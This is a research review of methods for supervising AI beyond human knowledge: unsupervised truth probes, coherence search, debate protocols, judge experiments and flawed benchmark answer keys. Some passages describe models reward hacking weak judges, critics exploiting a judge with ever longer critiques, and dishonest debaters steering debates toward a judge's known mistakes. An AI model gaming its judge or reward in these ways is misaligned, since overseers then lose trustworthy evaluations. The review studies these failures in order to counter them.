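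The blog task comes closest to showing that a model can outdo people without any labels. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own descriptions of themselves. Five human annotators reached 60% accuracy on a sample of 100 pairs, while ICM reached about 80%. If these figures hold for the same pairs, the model was right and the people were wrong on at least 20% of them. However, the annotators weren't trained for the task, and at 60% they may have been guessing much of the time rather than sharing a mistaken belief.

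ICM also worked on a much larger scale. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 label which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained in the same way on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from a reward model that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. That reward model had presumably learned from human preferences, so the test measured how well each assistant met those preferences.

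ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference. They counted a poem as good if it mentioned the sun, but instructed ICM only to label which of two poems was better. They had designed the task to be impossible, since the description contained no hint of this preference. ICM can recover only a concept that the model already associates with the task description. When the task is to label answers as true, that concept is the model's own understanding of truth, including its errors.

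ICM's mistakes also follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels with the same number of mistakes, placed at random. These labels worked considerably worse than ICM's as examples in a prompt. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, random mistakes did much less harm than a weak teacher's. ICM's mistakes probably match what the model would have answered anyway, so they don't disrupt its answers. If so, training on the labels would not push the model to correct them.

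### Three stress tests

Standard benchmarks may make unsupervised methods look better than they are. In February 2026 Canavan and colleagues argued that such benchmarks have three properties that help these methods: truth is the feature that stands out most, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these.

They tested CCS, the principal-component method, and bootstrapped prompting, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels claims over several rounds, each time using its previous labels as examples. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which learn from correct labels on easy questions in the hope of working on hard ones. The easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger. They then tried two possible remedies, training a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels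 together, and combining the scores of 128 or 256 different probes in an ensemble.

To test the effect of prominent features, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and made one of the two, chosen at random, stand out. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached one of the two answers. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Features that are more prominent to the model seem to interfere more with the search.

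Political statements were harder still. When asked about factual accuracy, most methods classified the speaker's political leaning instead, and only ensembles of principal-component probes followed the prompt. Those ensembles also failed on a set of online comments where toxicity was more prominent than sexual explicitness, and only bootstrapped prompting worked there. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offered a possible fix for such distractions, based on the observation that removing the most prominent feature may only expose another that isn't knowledge. The method groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately. It made no appreciable difference in Canavan and colleagues' test with the professor.

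Unbalanced data matters when looking for mistakes in human consensus, because most accepted beliefs in a well-studied field are true. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions among the training examples. When all of them were correct, CCS and the principal-component method became much less accurate. This was expected, because "Yes" is then always the true answer, and the normalisation that removes the last word should also remove the information about truth. Strangely, the same methods did as well as usual, or better, when every claim was wrong.

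A second test used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. The score was the chance that a method rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method except the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. The probe scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model because it was not trained on those sequences. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67.

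The last test mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores on the maths and neutral ones on the politics, so the researchers measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. Equal confidence on both would give 50%, and neutral scores on the politics would give close to 100%. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that classified the maths answers well. CCS largely separated maths questions from political ones instead of separating true from false.

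Mixed methods and ensembles helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself, or any method that retrains the model, so those might do better. The mixture of maths and politics was also artificial. The results on unbalanced data and prominent features are more worrying, because real uses are likely to involve both. People would use such methods where nobody has the right answers, so they couldn't tell a probe that had found political leaning from one that had found truth.

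### Does a truth probe carry over to other subjects?

If models represented truth the same way in every subject, researchers could learn to detect that representation on settled questions and then use it on unsettled ones. Easy-to-hard probes rely on this assumption. The successful transfer of CCS between tasks was an encouraging early sign, but more recent work suggests that what transfers may be something other than truth.

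*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it to be correct, two things that normally go together. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about actors, then judged their own answers. Lu looked for right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, while a probe for the model's opinion should do the opposite.

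The probes tracked the model's judgement more closely than correctness. Lu used one subject to fit one direction in the activations to correctness and another to the model's judgement of its own answers, then tested both on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement better than chance, while the correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance. Even probes trained only on correctness labels ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. The pattern also held on exam questions and TruthfulQA.

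Lu deliberately selected cases in which the models misjudged their own answers, so the result doesn't mean that such probes are usually wrong. In ordinary cases the two signals agree. A probe that tracks how the model itself rates an answer is well suited to detecting dishonesty. It is less useful for correcting human consensus, because a model that has absorbed a misconception will rate it as true, and the probe will reflect that rating in every subject.

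Models may not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The models had a distinct signal for statements with invented names, and they didn't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. Common probing methods found no reliable direction that transferred, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

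This undermines CCS's assumption that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. If a model has no information about a question, both answers may lack support, but CCS still trains the probe to choose one confidently. Models may often be in this position on questions that nobody has answered.

Models contain knowledge that doesn't always appear in their answers. Answers read from T5's activations were more accurate than the ones it gave, and Llama's score on TruthfulQA rose from about 60% to 91% without outside labels. The harder problem is identifying which of a model's internal signals tracks the truth without correct labels to check against.

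### When would coherence expose a shared mistake?

Checking answers for coherence can correct a majority's mistakes, because it evaluates the answers as a set. Suppose that a model has learned from many authors, and that 30% of them are specialists who answer ten health questions correctly. Each of the other authors has an 80% chance of believing a popular myth on each question, independently of the other questions. On every question, 56% of all authors give the wrong answer, so a majority vote would get all ten wrong. But about 30% of authors give the full set of correct answers, while only 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ = 7.5% give the full set of myths, and every other set is rarer. A search for the most probable set would therefore find all ten correct answers.

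The search will choose the myths if most of the other authors believe all ten. For example, if they believe each myth with a probability of 95%, 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ = 42% of all authors believe all ten. The search also can't correct a mistake that the specialists share. If they are all wrong about the tenth question, the most coherent set contains nine right answers and their one mistake.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, developed a theory around this kind of set. They define coherence as the log-probability that the pretrained model gives to all the answers together, adding one answer at a time:

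coherence = log P(first answer) + log P(second answer, given the first) + …

A set of answers is coherent if the model could describe it in few bits. In the paper's example, mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is the most coherent combination, although mayonnaise isn't the most popular sauce for either.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that this makes a pretrained model the best available starting point, though they stress that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice. The theorem has a more basic limitation on questions that people get wrong, because it measures accuracy against the process that generates the data. A pretrained model closely approximates what people write, including the mistakes they share,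 so the theorem gives no reason to expect that more coherence will bring the model closer to the truth on those questions.

Pushing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school maths problems, each time using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the average run peaked at 46% about halfway through. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the peak, but the researchers also saw some runs collapse into coherent but inaccurate answers. They recommend stopping early, though it would be hard to know when without correct answers to check against.

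In Krestnikov's experiments, language models did not favor the truth over a falsehood that was equally common and fully consistent. One experiment altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The altered paragraphs were as coherent as the originals, and small models trained on an equal mixture of the two preferred the original only 46% to 49% of the time. In mathematics, models of up to three billion parameters still showed no clear preference for the correct rule over a single false one. When the false rule was more common, the models preferred it, in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text and in 90% when it made up 80%.

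Mistakes are easier to catch when each one is made up separately. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, either honestly or with instructions to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it scored each one alone. But the honest solutions in a group helped it predict one another more than the deceptive ones did. This measure separated the two kinds well, even though the model could hardly have solved the problems itself.

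Popular misconceptions fall between these cases. The belief that the Earth is flat conflicts with time zones, flight routes and eclipses, which a model has learned about from thousands of independent sources. Keeping the belief would mean rejecting or explaining away many others. But the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis fits most of what people know about the body, since joints do wear out and repeated strain does damage some of them. Only a few medical studies contradict it, and a search could restore consistency by labelling those studies as wrong.

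A search for consistency must also include the statements that conflict. CCS checks each answer only against its own negation. ICM's explicit checks are almost as simple, although Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability may enforce subtler kinds of consistency. If every question in a set is about knuckles, neither method is designed to bring in what the model knows about cartilage. Researchers could test how much this matters by training a model on text that always asserts the same falsehood. They could then add independent facts that contradict it to the set of claims, a few at a time, and count how many it takes to change the falsehood's label.

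Some shared mistakes don't conflict with anything anyone has written down. The story that the elliptic-curve seeds came from a joke phrase was consistent with an NSA employee's recollection and with how a hash function works, so comparing it with other accepted beliefs would not have refuted it. Claude found the real origin by generating candidate seeds and checking them against the published ones.

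## Does debate let judges recognise answers they could not find themselves?

A search for consistency can miss a popular mistake because nobody has put the facts that contradict it into the set. Debate gives an opponent a reason to look for those facts. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and each earns its reward by winning. If one repeats a popular mistake, the other gains by exposing it, and the judge only has to follow the argument rather than find the answer.

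Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. The game has four steps:

1. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
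4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Once training is over, the developer can stop after the first step and use the answers. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question and expect the answer to vary with the setting.

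### From 64 numbers to one

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but one debater, Alice, says 19. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check them all.

Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob, her opponent, points to a half that is wrong, and Alice has to split that one in turn:

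| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge works out that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six additions and one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the same debate would need only 30 splits.

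The judge sees a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only because Bob chose it. If Alice's mistake had been somewhere else, he would have led the debate there.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how much a judge gains from this. Let H be the judge's procedure, q the question and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on the debaters' statements. Alice can win if:

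∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = true

In words, the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. Working alone, a judge whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the same judge can check solutions that are hard to find, which extends its reach to the class NP. With debates whose length may grow with the question, the judge can reach PSPACE, the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

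The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a fixed procedure that gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" reports one machine-learning experiment, in which a small network judged handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered with random pixels, but in the debates the successful lies were concentrated on a few confusions where the judge was weakest, such as passing off a 4 as a 9.

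### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which half of each range was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range but not which, so he will almost certainly challenge one that really is empty, and lose.

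AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after encountering it in debates between people. It undermines the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because Alice can easily produce such an argument, while refuting it could take Bob longer than the age of the universe.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

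1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of these a probability.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. That claim becomes the new topic, and Alice breaks it down in turn. She also scores if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted.
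5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't.

Suppose that Alice's argument has ten parts, that one of them is false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

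0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Bob never found the flaw, but Alice earned nothing by hiding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't profitably challenge on average, beyond a small margin, without using vastly more computing power than she does. (Their first version of the main theorem contained an error, which they corrected in a revision of July 2026.)

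The protocol achieves this by rejecting some correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on all ten parts of an argument, Bob can express a little doubt about each part and a lot about the conclusion, even when every part is true. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. The number ρ describes how stable it is. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

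The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of them did, the majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 100 indispensable steps has a ρ of 100, and in that case the protocol has no proven advantage over checking the whole argument.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, explains that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It is not yet known whether a judge can tell that evidence is independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that debate may not work, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence. Correlated votes are also hard to combine well.

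In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes praised the mathematics but objected that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell a correct but complicated argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that obfuscation is still an open problem and hopes to test how often it arises in practice. He also pointed out that Bob needs access to whatever Alice knows, which he has if, for example, both are copies of one model, so the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

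### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

The first clear successes with language models came in experiments that hid information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the plot. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after debates between models optimised to be persuasive, and 54% without debate. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate,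 because judges tended to believe whatever a good consultant told them.

But a judge who has never seen the story has no misconceptions about it, so such an experiment shows that debate can bring out missing evidence, which is easier than correcting a mistaken belief. Later in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind also tried tasks, including mathematics and programming, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

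Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason why debate helps in some of these cases and not in others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its assessment, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison there was no critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions:

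| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

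In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken, tending to summarise the objections instead. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

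Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the three that benefited also involved the most capable models. But a critic probably can't help a judge unless it has information the judge lacks. If both have learned the same misconception from the same kind of text, the critic has no such information to offer.

### Judges who start out wrong

People usually come to a question with some expectation about the answer. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time, then questioned it about topics they didn't know well. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers did better than the others on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall.

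*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. About half were wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

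Next, they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant, which the researchers had assigned to argue for either the true statement or the false one. The study kept 507 participants across five experiments, of whom the detailed results cover 493:

| What happened between the two answers | Sample | Right before | Right after | p-value |
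|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, in the group that later held discussions | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, in the group that later held discussions with two AI systems | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
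| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally look for values below 0.05. Carro and colleagues raised their p-values to account for the number of comparisons they made, which is why several equal 1.

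The first two rows look more convincing when broken down by who changed their mind. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer (35%). Of the 38 who were right, only four switched to the wrong one (11%). After consultancy, people switched at similar rates in both directions: 16 of the 39 who had been wrong (41%) and 18 of the 41 who had been right (44%). Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly.

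The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. The 92 people happened to start well below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, which left more room for improvement. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of ten points is still substantial for a few minutes' reading, but more than four in ten judges were wrong at the end.

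The question on a related subtopic was meant to test whether people had changed their general view or only their answer to the debated question. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores, 57.6% and 58.4%, as a sign that the correction carried over. The evidence is weak, because the uncertainty on the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points and the second score was not significantly better than guessing.

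Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy. The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards, each from three participants who had read the same debate. Voting cancelled some of the judges' independent errors, and the weights helped because confident judges were more often right. Among people whose confidence after the debate was at least 85, three quarters had chosen the true statement. In the human discussion groups, by contrast, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

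The people who matter most for the third bar are those who began with a false belief about the general topic. Among the 45 of them in the main debate experiment, the share choosing the true statement rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most still chose the false statement after reading the debate. This was the largest improvement of any group in the experiment, but on its own it isn't statistically significant after correction (p = 0.163).

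These beliefs were also easy to change, because Carro and colleagues deliberately picked unfamiliar subjects and average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. Someone who has believed for 30 years that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may be harder to persuade. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

### AI judges and panels

A developer who needs millions of verdicts can't get them all from people, so AI judges would have to give most of them. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models weaker than the debaters, and the results were mostly disappointing. Using its own beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and three other proprietary models didn't change significantly. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B dropping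 from 72.3% to 47.5%.

One likely reason is that the larger models already knew most of the facts. Debate could teach them little, but an eloquent case for a false statement could still mislead them. The researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief, to create judges that started out wrong. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But an instructed belief is more like a role than a misconception. The researchers also told the judges to change their view if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may just have been acting out its assigned role.

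Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and discussed the case, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, minority judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

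Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and minority judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had also given these judges different invented backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, copies of one model share their errors, so discussion among them would plausibly spread a mistake instead of exposing it.

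### Debate as a training signal

All of these studies used debate to evaluate answers from already trained models. Training a model on the verdicts is a harder test, because the model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge's verdict was its reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

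Without a critic, the model soon learned to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, so its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. Wen and colleagues saw the same problem, called reward hacking, with human evaluators. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the basic version. A model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the basic version and that model. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than reaching a higher one, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop.

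An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but adding a round in which the model replied to the critic offset the effect. This suggests that a better-structured debate can partly compensate for a worse judge. The judge in the main experiment solved 66.7% of the problems on its own, so the trained model scored about eight points higher than the judge did.

The main remaining problem was that the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing ever longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which accuracy improved but exploitation got worse.

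Mathematics also suits debate because a critic can point to one faulty line, which the judge can recheck without assessing the rest. Since one model played both roles, the critic could not expose mistakes that the model was unable to recognise.

### When the judge believes the falsehood

A judge's own error can make the wrong debater win, as the debate about primes shows if the roles are swapped. Alice now gives the right total, 18, and Bob says 19. But the judge, like many people at first glance, thinks that 51 is prime. Bob disputes the range from 33 to 64, then 49 to 64, and so on down to the number 51. Alice says that 51 isn't prime, but the judge disagrees, so Bob wins.

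The judge was right about 63 of the 64 numbers, which is an error rate of less than 2% on numbers picked at random. But Bob didn't pick at random, and a debater that knows the judge's one mistake can steer every debate about the total to that number. A panel of three could outvote one judge's slip, but a panel of any size will rule for Bob if everyone mistakes 51 for a prime.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which shows that systematic errors by judges can let a dishonest debater win in this way, and suggests diverse juries as a possible remedy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues more broadly that optimisation concentrates a system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The successful lies about handwritten digits were an early example, since they clustered on the digits the judge confused most.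 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving went on to work, lists good human input as something debate still needs, separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

A second UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), sketches a protocol that would tolerate some errors of this kind. Suppose judges are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on any 1% of questions. If Alice still wins, her argument didn't depend on the judge being right about any particular 1%. This protects against false claims that happen to benefit from a shared error.

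It is less useful for establishing an unpopular truth. Questions about finger joints make up well under 1% of all the questions people ask, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them, and Alice could never prove anything about them. A commenter on the post made a similar objection using an example from computer science. The post itself raises another difficulty, which is that the 1% has to refer to a particular range of questions. People may be reliable on the questions they normally meet but much less so on the strange ones that trained debaters would steer them towards.

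But in the debate about 51, Alice gave up too early. She could have added that 51 is 3 × 17, and a judge who can multiply would have had to admit the mistake. Debate can expose a shared error about a conclusion if the refutation can continue to steps that people get right. The same is true of the bridge that every guidebook credits to the wrong engineer. A model answering alone might never compare the two dates that refute the guidebooks, but an opponent rewarded for winning has an incentive to do so. The judge would still have to decide which sources to trust, and people can share errors about that too.

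Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, asking whether any argument would move a judge who already believed the false answer. They pointed to research on belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a short debate can partly overcome a false prior belief. In the 36 three-person groups where most members started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right 19% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards.

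If a developer used verdicts like these as a reward, the false statement would win 56% of the time. Training would then push the model towards the popular mistake, as it would if most raters approved of a myth. The sample is small enough, though, that the true figure could be below 50%. Once debate persuades more than half of the judges of the true answer, training favours the truth. Barnes has argued that experiments should aim for this kind of reliability, with well-informed, well-trained judges who study each case in depth, rather than look for a statistically significant gain from brief debates.

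## How could anyone tell that the model is right and the consensus wrong?

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, and that its answer key is wrong on 50 of them because the experts who wrote it share 50 mistakes. Three models take the test:

| Model | Questions truly answered correctly | Score according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 950 |
| Shares the key's 50 mistakes and makes no others | 950 | 1,000 |
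| Shares the key's 50 mistakes and makes 40 others | 910 | 960 |

The third model made 90 mistakes and still scored higher than the model that made none. The 50 points that the perfect model lost look like ordinary errors if you see only the scores.

### Errors in answer keys

A 5% error rate is realistic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) rechecked thousands of questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contain an error. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence conflicts with about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

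Humanity's Last Exam may have such a high rate of wrong answer keys because it includes only questions on which leading models were marked wrong. Suppose the initial pool had 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models could answer 80% correctly. The filter would keep 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys. It would also keep nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a correct answer would not match the key. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to about 21%.

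Programming tests have the same problem, even though a computer does the grading. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from a well-known set of 500. OpenAI chose tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working programs that differed from the expected one in some detail. Others checked for features that the task had never mentioned. Solutions had also leaked into training data, and a model that has memorized the expected solution can pass a test that nobody could pass from the task description alone.

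Correcting a test's answer key can change which model scores best. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. On the photographs whose labels they corrected, simpler networks tended to beat more powerful ones that had outscored them under the original labels. The powerful networks had apparently learned systematic mistakes in the training labels, and the original test labels contained the same mistakes.

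For some questions, the answer key can only be somebody's current judgement. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scored chatbots on 22 questions about topics such as voter ID and asylum support, against answers written by the charity's fact checkers. It found that chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current. An answer key can also go out of date, and a chatbot that correctly gave the new rules would then lose marks.

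The questions a strong model gets "wrong" are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key, especially if several models independently give the same answer. But somebody still has to settle each case. If the experts who wrote the key only reread the question, they will probably repeat any mistakes they share, so the recheck needs evidence they didn't use the first time.

### What disagreement with experts shows

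Research planning has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Every other model scored within two standard deviations of 50%, so guessing could explain its result.

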